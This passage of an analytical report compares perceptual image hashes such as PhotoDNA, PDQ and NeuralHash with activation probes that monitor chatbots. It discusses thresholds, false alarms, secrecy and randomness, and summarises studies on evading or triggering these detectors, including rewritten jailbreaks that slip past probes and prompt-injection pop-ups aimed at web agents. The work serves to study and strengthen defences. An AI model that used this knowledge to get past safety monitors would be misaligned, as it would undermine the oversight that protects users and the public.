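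More than 99.9% of the pictures evaded detection, and the only failure was one picture tested against aHash. Most pictures needed a few hundred rounds of adjustment. Even at the loosest thresholds, the share of pictures that evaded detection with a typical change of a tenth of the brightness range or less was between 73.4% (PDQ) and 100% (pHash continuous). The researchers call changes of this size imperceptible, though they might show in plain areas such as a clear sky.

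The table shows how many harmless images each hash would flag per day on WhatsApp, with the threshold in brackets.

| Hash | Strictest threshold | Middle threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 2 million (6 of 64 bits) | 104 million (10) | 3.3 billion (14) |
| pHash continuous | 18 million (0.6) | 179 million (1.1) | 660 million (1.6) |
| aHash | 175 million (3 of 64 bits) | 496 million (5) | 1.1 billion (7) |
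| dHash | 3 million (4 of 64 bits) | 106 million (9) | 796 million (12) |
| PDQ | 1 million (70 of 256 bits) | 130 million (85) | 1.6 billion (90) |

Jain and colleagues conclude that thresholds wide enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day, but their own estimates exceed a billion for only three of the five hashes.

These figures are rough. They assume 4.5 billion images a day, WhatsApp's volume in 2017, and that one image in 10,000 is illegal. ImageNet photographs without faces also poorly represent what people send each other. Many real lists are longer than 100,000 images, which increases false alarms. With 500,000 listed images, PDQ's false positive rate at its strictest threshold was 0.11%, which would wrongly flag about 5 million images a day instead of 1 million.

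A loose enough threshold catches most disguised pictures. With 500,000 listed images and the loosest thresholds, only 3.4% of disguised pictures escaped pHash and 23.4% escaped PDQ. But a disguised picture could be caught simply because its new hash was close to that of a different listed image. At its loosest threshold, pHash flagged 73% of harmless pictures even with the shorter list.

For pHash continuous, Jain and colleagues also calculated the minimum change an attacker must make to a picture. They proved that the hash's main calculation can't change the code by more than the attacker changes the picture, with both measured as straight-line distances. At a threshold of 1.6, the attacker must therefore change the pixels by a total distance of at least 1.6. Spread over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that is a typical change of 1.6/32 per pixel, or 5% of the brightness range. At a threshold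 of 0.6, the minimum is 1.9%. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.6 makes the minimum change 2.7 times as large, but it multiplies the estimated false alarms by 37.

For 96% of pictures, the black-box attack needed at most twice the smallest possible change. Two white-box methods designed to reach that minimum succeeded less often than the black-box attack, on 98.4% and 62.2% of pictures, probably because some of the changes they calculated would have pushed pixels outside the permitted range.

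A platform could instead leave the threshold alone and add disguised copies to its list. The researchers tested this by making 50 disguised versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' codes typically differed from one another by about the threshold distance, so listing one version would not reliably catch another.

### PhotoDNA at 150 and 175

Earlier research recommended a PhotoDNA threshold between 150 and 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both values on the 202,599 CelebA portraits.

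| | Distance 150 | Distance 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| False matches found | 1 | 32 |
| Portraits involved in a false match | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Same share, estimated for 100 million portraits | 0.51% | 16.1% |

The looser threshold found 294 more near-duplicates and 31 more false matches in a collection that contains thousands of near-duplicates. Where copies of listed images are very rare, loosening the threshold in the same way could add many more false matches than true ones. The relative increase in false matches is also uncertain, because the stricter threshold produced only one, and that count could easily have been zero or three.

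The percentages describe matches within one set of portraits, not the rates at which a platform would flag uploads. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider them consistent with the 0.12% false positive rate that Meta reported for 2024, but Meta's figure includes only the errors that remained after appeals. They point out that an account may stay suspended during an appeal, and that its owner can lose access to personal data while waiting.

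Neither threshold would stop the white-box attacks on PhotoDNA, which can give a disguised picture a distant code.

### Apple's threshold for whole accounts

Apple's plan also set a threshold for the number of matches in an account, initially 30, because some individual matches would be wrong.

Apple used secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces, to keep the vouchers unreadable until an account reached the threshold number of matches. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so that any ten shares reveal the secret but nine reveal nothing about it. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers to stop Apple from counting the matches on an account below the threshold.

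Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. It based this partly on a test in which 100 million harmless photographs produced three false matches with the hashes of known illegal images. Another test, with 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, produced none. To be cautious, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million and assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. It described the margin in the error rate as two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

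If false matches are independent, Apple's claim holds. At an error rate of one in a million, a library of N photographs would average N/1,000,000 false matches. The chance of reaching 30 rises to one in a trillion only when the average is about 5.8, which would take 5.8 million photographs. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, a library of 58,000 photographs would be within Apple's one-in-a-trillion limit.

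The claim is much weaker if false matches come in groups. Suppose someone has 20,000 photographs, the error rate is one in a million, and false matches always come in sets of ten similar pictures. Three false sets would then reach the threshold of 30. The chance of that is about one in 750 million, more than a thousand times Apple's limit. *ftpsi parameters*, an independent analysis of the plan, objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photographs and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of images alike. The natural collisions that researchers later found among faces support this objection.

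Apple intended to publish the threshold and let users check it on their phones. Outsiders could then have verified the system, but offenders would also have learned how many known images they could store unnoticed. Apple accepted this risk, since it described the system as a way to find collections of illegal images.

Flagging an account only after a set number of matches does little against people who disguise their images. Jain and colleagues modelled offenders who send 1,000 images, including 100 disguised illegal ones, and other users who send 1,000 harmless images. Both groups were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because the hash flagged disguised illegal images about as often as harmless ones. The rule still works against people who share unaltered copies.

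### How Google DeepMind set its probes' thresholds

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe's error rates into one weighted average. False alarms on everyday prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations 2. However, the data they used to choose thresholds contained only short everyday prompts and plain short attacks. In practice, they therefore chose the threshold with the lowest value of

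(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55

Under this rule, one extra percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile only if it reduces misses by at least ten points. Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of everyday prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while another flags 1% and misses 6%. The formula gives 1.36% for the first and 1.45% for the second, so the researchers would choose the first, even though it misses more attacks.

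The researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. The table shows how this affected the selected design.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Plain attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
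| Attacks in conversations missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The new weights roughly tripled the false alarms on all three kinds of single prompt and halved the misses on plain attacks. They helped less with rewritten attacks. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept, so the table may not show the effect of the threshold alone.

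The MultiMax probe that missed only 3.94% of the rewritten attacks also flagged 43.97% of harmless very long prompts, although its false positive rate on short coding prompts was just 1.88%.

### Thresholds set on the wrong traffic

A threshold produces the intended false alarm rate only if the harmless traffic resembles the examples developers used to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors based on a model's internal state. A threshold intended to flag 5% of harmless prompts came close to that rate on new prompts from the same curated collection, but exceeded it on prompts from real users. The kind of prompts used to set the threshold caused the difference, not how many there were.

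*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates how many harmless examples developers need before they can be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless traffic. Suppose they set the threshold at the highest score among m examples. If 5% of all harmless traffic scored higher than that, the chance of drawing m examples without seeing such a score would be 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same calculation requires about 3,000 examples. It assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same traffic the monitor will screen, and it does not estimate how many attacks the threshold will catch.

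Alfano and colleagues show that a looser threshold adds more false alarms on some kinds of traffic than on others. They tested two thresholds, set to flag at most 1% and at most 5% of their difficult harmless conversations. On a separate set of isolated requests, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one raised the share of harmful requests caught from 67.6% to 78.7%, and the share of harmless security requests flagged from 2.0% to 5.7%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the same change raised false alarms only from 0.09% to 0.56%, so programmers would hardly notice it, though security professionals might.

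For some traffic, no tested setting works well. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. With thresholds carried over from other data, its main probes blocked most of the harmless requests. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many of the harmful ones.

Retraining a detector can increase false alarms, just as moving its threshold can. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studied malicious pop-ups designed to take control of AI agents browsing the web. Retraining one detector on these attacks cut their success rate from around 90% to zero for both agents tested. But false alarms on similar pop-ups with legitimate notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to respond to the pop-ups themselves, not just the malicious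 instructions in them.

### Rare attacks among millions of requests

Error rates alone don't show how many alarms will be genuine. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and uses a probe with the selected design's error rates of 0.7% for false alarms and 8.58% for misses. (The traffic figures are invented, since companies don't publish the real ones.)

| | Requests | Alarms |
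|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | about 91 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 70,000 |

Only about one alarm in 770 is genuine. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 2,300 hours. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 109,000. A low-compute probe is therefore more useful for choosing what a second detector should examine than for blocking requests or reporting users.

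Kramár and colleagues' formula weights the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms counts the same as a rise of one percentage point in misses. But harmless requests outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one in this example, so under the formula, catching one more attack offsets 10,000 extra false alarms.

If all 100 attacks were rewritten ones, the selected design would catch about 58. The MultiMax probe with the 3.94% miss rate would catch 96, but its 1.88% false-alarm rate would also produce about 188,000 false alarms. That is roughly 3,000 more false alarms for each additional attack caught.

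An account-level threshold like Apple's would reduce the number of ordinary users flagged by mistake. Suppose a company reviews an account only after five alarms in 100 requests. If false alarms are independent, someone who sends 100 everyday coding prompts has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. But someone who asks 100 harmless security questions, which have a false positive rate of 6.71%, has about an 80% chance. The rule would mostly select people who work in security. It would also miss an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, whereas Apple's system was designed to detect collections of images.

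### Alarms triggered on purpose

Evaders can unintentionally help attackers who want a detector to flag harmless content. If a defender loosens the threshold to catch more disguised content, those attackers can trigger the detector with smaller changes to harmless content.

With image hashes, an attacker who planted 30 forged pictures in a victim's account would reach Apple's threshold without relying on chance. Apple therefore planned to check matches with a second, independent hash before showing low-resolution copies to its staff. Educated Guesswork notes that the second hash was meant to limit how many false matches staff had to review. The staff would have seen that the planted pictures were harmless and left the account open. A platform that suspends accounts before anyone looks at the pictures would protect the victim less.

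A chatbot request normally counts against the account that sent it. To incriminate someone else, an attacker would have to get text into that person's requests, for example through a shared template or a document the model reads. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied this kind of attack on safeguards that read text in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. With white-box access to Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, they found that adding about 30 characters could make it block more than 97% of users' harmless requests.

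An attack can also damage people's trust in the detector. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) made small changes to news texts and film reviews so that three detectors would falsely report attempts to fool a text classifier. Average detection accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset, while the classifier they protected still labelled the texts correctly. Moderators who kept finding nothing wrong might start to ignore the alarms. A simple check of the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost accuracy.

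No one appears to have published a comparable test on activation monitors. The text safeguards in these studies work differently, so we can't infer from their results how easily an attacker could trigger a probe. But an attacker may not need any special technique to flood a probe with false alarms, since the selected design already flagged about one in 15 harmless security questions.

The effect of a flood depends on how many alarms reviewers normally receive. In the example above, 7,000 planted alarms would add only 10% to the 70,000 false ones. If the company had reduced its false alarms to 100, the same flood would increase the queue from about 190 alarms to about 7,200. Planting 7,000 alarms would probably be harder in such a precise system, and each attempt would put the sender's account at risk.

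## Does keeping a detector secret protect it?

Secrecy delayed attacks on perceptual hashes but did not prevent them. There was no public copy of PhotoDNA for nearly twelve years, while NeuralHash became public about two weeks after Apple announced its plan to use it. PhotoDNA's secrecy also hid its weaknesses from the people who relied on it. An activation monitor that stays on a company's own servers should be easier to keep secret than either hash, but attackers can evade a probe without seeing it.

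### How the two hashes became public

Microsoft donated PhotoDNA to NCMEC in December 2009 (Microsoft, 2009). Companies that wanted the software had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Prokos, Fendley and colleagues in *Squint Hard Enough*. Neither Microsoft nor NCMEC explained why, but the researchers presume that both feared public analysis would make the system less effective. Microsoft also offered PhotoDNA as an online service, so customers could check images without holding a copy of the program. It vets applicants for this service and can suspend their access at any time.

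In 2020 somebody extracted a working copy of PhotoDNA from forensic software, and in 2021 it appeared online. Researchers could use the leaked program to compute codes without knowing how it worked, which was enough to start testing it. Prokos and colleagues published attacks in November 2021. A month later, Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* used the leaked copy to train a neural network that turned codes back into thumbnail-quality pictures. In March 2026, Deryck and colleagues published the first mathematical description of PhotoDNA, along with white-box attacks.

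Apple announced its scanning plan in early August 2021. On 18 August a programmer published what they described as an implementation of NeuralHash, and within hours someone else reported a collision, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of press reports and comments. Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) notes that the algorithm was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, but Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

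Later evidence supports Green. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested the newer NeuralHash on Macs, its network had not been reverse-engineered, but they could still run it, and they found false matches between faces much as before. Outsiders who have a copy of a hash to run can measure its errors even if they don't know how it works.

Apple had not relied on keeping NeuralHash secret. In its security review, Apple argued that researchers could inspect the code on the phone and confirm that it compared photos only with the list of known illegal images. Being able to study the code also helped anyone who wanted to attack it.

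### The algorithm, the list and the threshold

A detector can have several secrets, and losing one does not necessarily expose the others.

| | Algorithm | List of known images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Secret until the leak | Closely guarded | Not public |
| PDQ | Public since 2019 | Closely guarded | Each platform sets its own |
| NeuralHash in Apple's plan | On the phone | On the phone, but encrypted | 30 matches per account, which Apple planned to publish |
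| Probe on a company's servers | Some designs published, trained weights private | None | Private |

Keeping the list secret hinders forgers more than evaders. An evader already has the picture to be disguised and can compute its code with a copy of the algorithm. A forger needs a code from the list, though not the illegal image itself. Prokos and colleagues point out that if phones held a readable list, anyone could also check whether a picture would match before sending it.

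Apple intended to prevent this by encrypting the list, but abandoned the plan before anybody could find out how well that would work.

A secret list also makes it hard for the public to check that a government has not added political images. To address this, Apple planned to include only codes that at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied independently. It also planned to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted list, so users could check that their phones had the same list as everyone else's. An auditor could confirm that Apple had combined the lists correctly without seeing the images or their codes.

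The threshold seems to be the least valuable of the three secrets. Prokos and colleagues did not know which threshold platforms use for PhotoDNA, so they estimated one from 157 distinct photographs. The closest two were 1,809 apart, and the researchers adopted a threshold of 1,800. (They added up the differences between the 144 numbers in each code, which gives larger figures than a straight-line distance. If every number differed by 12.5, the sum would be 1,800 and the straight-line distance 150.)

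An attacker who does not know the threshold can allow a wide margin. Prokos and colleagues altered a picture of a boat until its code was 4,000 from the original's, more than twice their assumed threshold of 1,800, and the boat was still fairly clear. They had to change the picture about 2.6 times as much as they did to reach the threshold. This is only one example, but it suggests that hiding the threshold does little more than make an evader accept a somewhat worse picture.

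### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two research groups studied black-box attacks on hashes, in which the attacker submits images, called queries. Prokos and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA and PDQ are vulnerable to them. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, conclude that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust.

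The forgery tests differ most:

| | Prokos and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 30 pairs | 100 pictures |
| Queries per attack | About 2 million for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ | At most 5,000 |
| Limit on visible change | None | A typical change of a tenth of the brightness range |
| Distance that counts as a match | Below 1,800 for PhotoDNA, below 90 of 256 bits for PDQ | Less than 10% of bits differ |
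| Success against PhotoDNA | 83% to 90% | 0% |
| Success against PDQ | 100% | 0% |

The query totals in the middle column come from Madden and colleagues because Prokos and colleagues report only the number of rounds. The PhotoDNA success rates are less certain than they look because they come from the paper's tables, which compare several versions of the attack, while its text reports success for 17 of the 30 pairs.

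Madden and colleagues define a match much more strictly than Prokos and colleagues do. The PDQ codes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of 256 bits. To forge a match, an attacker has to make about 40 more bits agree under Prokos and colleagues' definition, and about 100 more under Madden and colleagues' definition.

But this does not explain the zeros, because Madden and colleagues' forgeries of PDQ still failed when up to 40% of the bits could differ, a looser definition than the 35% that Prokos and colleagues allowed. The number of queries and the limit on visible change must therefore account for much of the gap, along with any difference in the quality of the attacks. Madden and colleagues calculate that the forgeries in the earlier study changed pictures by an average of 0.19 of the brightness range for PhotoDNA and 0.42 for PDQ. Both averages exceed their own limit of 0.1, which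 applies even to a forgery that matches perfectly.

The definition of success matters much more for evasion. The table shows how the best results Madden and colleagues achieved within their limits varied with how much of the code had to change.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA evaded | PDQ evaded | NeuralHash evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
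| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Madden and colleagues emphasise the 30% row because the codes of most unrelated pictures differ by more than that. A 30% standard is reasonable for PDQ if a platform uses thresholds like those Jain and colleagues tested, which ranged from 27% to 35% of the bits. It is much too strict for NeuralHash under Apple's plan, which required an exact match, so changing a single bit would prevent one.

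The PhotoDNA column is harder to interpret, and its 92% may overstate how often the attack would evade a real system. PhotoDNA's code consists of 144 eight-bit numbers, and real systems compare the numbers, not the bits. If one number rises from 127 to 128, all eight of its bits change, but the distance between the codes barely changes. In a separate test by Madden and colleagues, resizing changed at least 20% of PhotoDNA's bits for 55% of pictures, yet in Steinebach's tests, shrinking pictures to half size hardly affected PhotoDNA.

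More queries seem to help a great deal against PDQ. An earlier attack by Jain and colleagues evaded its loosest threshold with 73% of pictures, compared with 1% in the 30% row above, under about the same limit on visible change. That attack used up to 8 million queries, according to Madden and colleagues. The methods also differed, so the number of queries may not explain the whole gap.

### How many queries can an attacker make?

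Someone with a leaked copy of the detector can make as many queries as their computer can run, without anyone noticing. Prokos and colleagues needed about four hours for each PhotoDNA forgery, or roughly 140 queries a second. At that speed, 5,000 queries take about 36 seconds. Madden and colleagues present their query limit as realistic, but they also explain that their copies of the hashes ran slowly, which restricted how many queries they could make.

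An attacker without a copy has to use a live service. Even 5,000 queries may be too many, because each one uploads a version of the picture, and any match could lead to a report to the authorities. The service also would not normally return the code, whereas Madden and colleagues' attacker saw the full code after every query, so their figures do not show how well a fully secret hash would resist attack.

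Prokos and colleagues came closer to this situation when they disguised the boat. Their attack used only whether a picture matched, and it took less than an hour. They reported no success rate for it, and they ran the attack on the leaked copy, where a match had no consequences.

They also trained a neural network to imitate the hash, to test whether an attacker could do without the real one. Forgeries designed on the imitation never worked against PhotoDNA or PDQ, so in that test access to a running copy mattered a great deal, even though the attackers could not inspect it.

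Secrecy gives a detector little protection against ordinary edits, which require no queries. Madden and colleagues rotated 1,000 pictures by random amounts. Rotation changed at least 30% of the hash bits for every picture with PhotoDNA and PDQ, and for 96% of pictures with NeuralHash. A filter that darkens the edges of a picture had the same effect on 94% of pictures with PhotoDNA, 57% with NeuralHash and 44% with PDQ.

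Attackers may also need fewer queries as methods improve. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used language models to help search for forgery attacks on four hashes. The resulting attacks matched or exceeded earlier black-box success rates with substantially fewer queries.

### What PhotoDNA's secrecy hid

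PhotoDNA's secrecy probably delayed attacks by capable outsiders, since published attacks followed within months of the leak. But it's hard to tell how much of the twelve-year delay secrecy caused. Facebook made PDQ public with *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), yet Jain and colleagues didn't publish their attack on it until two years later. Interest in attacking hashes grew in 2021, when Apple's plan and the debate over scanning encrypted messages made the hashes' weaknesses more important. Criminals may also have found ways around PhotoDNA without publishing them.

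The harm secrecy does to defenders is easier to see. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was at most one in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, PhotoDNA's co-creator, which does not explain how it was obtained. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had already set the same number as a requirement in 2008, before PhotoDNA's release. People may therefore have accepted a design target as a measurement, without anyone outside being able to check it.

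Microsoft's claim that nobody could recreate an image from its PhotoDNA hash also went largely unchallenged for years. Athalye suggests that researchers had paid PhotoDNA little attention because its design was closed. One exception was a 2019 study conducted with Microsoft, which concluded that the hashes resisted attempts to classify the original images. Two years later, Athalye used the leaked copy to recover rough faces and body shapes from hashes.

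Madden and colleagues dispute how serious this is. In their tests, the reconstructed faces were too vague to identify anyone, and reconstruction failed on a more varied set of pictures. But outsiders could have debated this in 2009 if they had been able to test the hash.

PDQ's openness did not make it an easier target than PhotoDNA in tests by Prokos and colleagues. They forged a PDQ match in every case, but they had to change the pictures much more than with PhotoDNA, and they judged PDQ somewhat more resistant overall. Platforms could also plan for attacks, because PDQ's documentation included a warning that it was not designed to withstand them.

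Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel want companies to publish their hash designs and test methods. Publishing the test methods and results would have shown that the error rate was unsupported, without revealing the list or giving attackers a copy of the program.

### Secrecy on a company's servers

When a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, users cannot see the activations, the probe's weights or the threshold. They may know the general design, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published research on their probes. Modern encryption similarly combines a public method with a private key.

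A probe should be easier to keep secret than PhotoDNA because only one company needs a copy, whereas Microsoft and NCMEC had to share PhotoDNA with many organisations for it to be useful. A probe is also easier to replace after a leak, since the company can train a new one for the same model. Replacing PhotoDNA would mean recomputing the codes on every list. However, a new probe trained on the same data might share the old one's blind spots.

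A user can still learn from a refusal or an interrupted reply that something stopped the request, but not whether it was a probe, another detector or the model's own training. In Anthropic's cascade, the first-stage probe never blocks a reply on its own, so a refusal doesn't directly reveal the probe's threshold. Even if users could see a probe's yes-or-no decisions, each would give them at most one bit of information, compared with 1,152 bits for a PhotoDNA code.

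A monitor that only records alarms reveals even less. If the company closes an account days later, the user may not know which request was responsible. But by then the user has already received the answers, so the company has to choose between stopping harmful replies and revealing less about its monitor. A ban is also less of a deterrent to anyone who can easily open new accounts.

The disguised boat shows that limited feedback does not guarantee safety. That attack relied on gradually changing a picture, which is much harder to do with text. There is no equivalent test on a probe, so we don't know how many refusals an attacker would need to see before finding a wording that gets past it.

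Google DeepMind's rewriting test is the clearest evidence that keeping a detector secret is not enough to protect it. A language model with no access to the selected probe's weights or scores rewrote the attacks, and the probe still missed 42% of them.

Even if the model's weights are public, an attacker who wants to test prompts privately still has to imitate the company's secret probe. Attempts to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ failed, but this is little evidence that imitating a probe would be hard, because those attempts had to reproduce an entire hash and a probe outputs only one score. Nobody appears to have published a test of how hard private probes are to imitate.

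There also appears to be no public study that compares attackers who know a company's probe with attackers who don't. Companies could run this comparison by giving the probe to one group of internal testers and withholding it from another. They could then publish both evasion rates without releasing the probe. The difference between the rates would show how much protection secrecy adds, and therefore how much a leak would remove.

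## Does randomness protect a detector?

Random variation in a detector's answers can slow an attacker who relies on those answers, but the attacker can recover some of the lost information by making more queries. Randomness can also make the detector less accurate on ordinary inputs and let a persistent attacker through by luck. One promising defence for perceptual hashes uses random numbers but doesn't need to keep them secret. Nobody appears to have tested deliberate randomness as a defence for activation probes.

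### How noise misleads an attacker

An attacker who can't inspect a detector has to learn from how its outputs change. Suppose an edit lowers a detector's score by 0.01. If the detector always gives the same score for the same input, two queries are enough to show that the edit helped. If it adds random noise of about 0.1 to every score, the edit will look helpful in only about 53% of such comparisons, compared with 50% for an edit that does nothing.

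An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated answers, but halving it takes four times as many queries. To reduce the noise to half the size of the 0.01 effect, the attacker would have to query each version of the input about 800 times.

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied this defence by adding noise to every picture before an image classifier processed it. They found that the defence works only when the noise is large compared with the small edits the attacker uses as tests. When the two were equally small, one standard attack almost never failed. Attackers can respond with larger test edits, but these give less accurate guidance. Making them five times as large raised the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to between 23% and 26%. More noise also makes the classifier worse at recognising ordinary pictures,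 which limits how much the defender can add.

Researchers disagree about how much averaging helps attackers. Qin and colleagues conclude that it has a limited effect, while Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that determined attackers can overcome random defences by averaging or making more queries. How much averaging helps probably depends on how many queries the attacker can make. An attacker who is limited to 5,000 queries and repeats each one ten times can test only 500 edits.

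In experiments on image classifiers, randomness gave some protection, but attackers could sometimes weaken or overcome it by averaging repeated answers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested noise added to the numbers inside a classifier. Averaging five or ten answers weakened the defence even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but some protection remained. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), white-box attackers overcame noisy outputs by averaging a few samples, but black-box attackers who averaged still succeeded much less often than they did without the defence.

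Many of these defences protect services that return scores. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply a classifier's raw scores by a random factor, which changes the reported confidence but not the verdict. They state that this doesn't work against attackers who see only the verdict. A scanning service or chatbot normally reveals only the verdict, so noise in its hidden scores would mislead attackers only if it changed some verdicts, and it could then change them for ordinary users too.

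### Flipping hash bits at random

Madden and colleagues applied the idea to perceptual hashes. Slight edits to a picture already change its hash's bits somewhat unpredictably, and the researchers propose also flipping a random 10% of the bits. They tested the defence on 100 pictures, with the same limits on queries and visible change as in their undefended tests, and counted an attack as successful if it changed at least 30% of the bits. Flipping bits cut the best success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash.

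They attacked the defended hashes with the same methods they had used on the undefended ones, and report no test against an attacker who adapts to the flips. If the hash flips different bits on every query, the flips will tend to cancel out over repeated queries of the same picture, as noise in a score does. An attacker who knew about the defence might therefore do better than 27% and 2%.

The benefit also depends on how many bits an evader has to change. When changing 10% of the bits was enough, the best success rate against NeuralHash fell from 99% to 21%, but the rate against PhotoDNA stayed at 100%. PhotoDNA's bits change easily, even from resizing a picture, so an attacker may need little guidance to change 10% of them.

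Flipping 20% or 30% of the bits instead of 10% barely changed any of the results. This may mean that flipping 10% already removes most of the guidance an attacker can get from the code.

### What the flips cost

Madden and colleagues did not report how flipping affects ordinary matching, but for PDQ we can estimate the effect from the recommended threshold. Meta's documentation, as quoted by a PDQ software package on pkg.go.dev, treats two codes as a match if they differ in at most 31 of the 256 bits. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), an early test of the hash, reports a threshold of 30 from PDQ's developers.

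If the platform flipped 10% of each code's 256 bits, or about 26, and compared the result with an unflipped list, even an untouched copy would differ from its listed code in those bits, leaving room for only 5 more before the match failed. An edit that changed 8 bits would usually prevent a match, although a few of the flips might happen to undo its changes. In tests by Madden and colleagues, resizing changed at least 10% of PDQ's bits for 27% of pictures, so the system would almost certainly miss all of those pictures.

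The flips would also make evasion easier. An evader normally has to change 32 bits to exceed a threshold of 31, but with the flips, changing 8 would usually be enough. The platform could compensate by raising the threshold to 57. This is still stricter than the thresholds of 70 to 90 that Jain and colleagues tested, but more unrelated pictures would match than at 31.

The other two hashes would fare worse. Flipping even one bit would break the exact NeuralHash match that Apple's plan required. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) found that compression changed an average of 0.8% of NeuralHash's bits, cropping 6% and adding a border 7.6%. Flipping 10% at random would therefore change more bits than any of these edits.

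Flipping the leading bit of one of the 144 numbers in PhotoDNA's code changes that number by 128. If 10% of all bits were flipped, an untouched copy would typically be more than 500 away from the original, far beyond the recommended thresholds of 150 to 175.

A platform could avoid these drawbacks by matching the true codes and flipping bits only in the codes it shows to outsiders. But a scanning service doesn't need to show anyone the codes. If the hash runs on the user's device, an attacker might be able to read the code before the flips.

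### Trying the same input again

Randomness can also help an attacker who keeps trying. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

Suppose a detector has an independent 90% chance of catching a disguised picture on each attempt. If an attacker submits each of 100 disguised pictures ten times, about 65 of them will get through at least once. A detector without randomness that catches 90 of the 100 will catch the same 90 however many times the attacker submits them.

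Lucas and colleagues demonstrated this with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over altered copies of an input. *CluCERT* uses the same method for text. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less robust than one that used the same alterations every time, even when each verdict was a vote over 100 copies.

They also compared random and fixed versions of three image defences under white-box attack. For two of the defences, both versions were about equally robust. For the third, the random version withstood attacks on 88% of pictures and the fixed version on 67%, but a version that alternated between just two noise patterns reached 83%. The researchers conclude that most of the protection came from other parts of the defences, such as voting or removing noise, rather than from unpredictability.

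Random bit flips would expose PDQ to the same problem. If each bit had an independent 10% chance of flipping, about 11% of untouched copies would differ from the listed code in more than 31 bits. A person could then get an unaltered picture past the system by luck. However, Lucas and colleagues assume that failed attempts have few consequences for the attacker, which isn't true of uploading known illegal images.

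### Random weights that don't have to be secret

In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues use randomness differently. They draw a set of random weights once, when they design the hash, and use them for every picture, so the same picture always gets the same code.

Their method applies to pHash and PDQ. In these hashes, each bit records whether the strength of one wave-like pattern in the image is above or below the median. A few patterns are very strong and most are weak, so many strengths lie close to the median, where a small edit can flip their bits. RD-PHash replaces each strength with a weighted sum of all of them, which spreads the large values more evenly across the bits.

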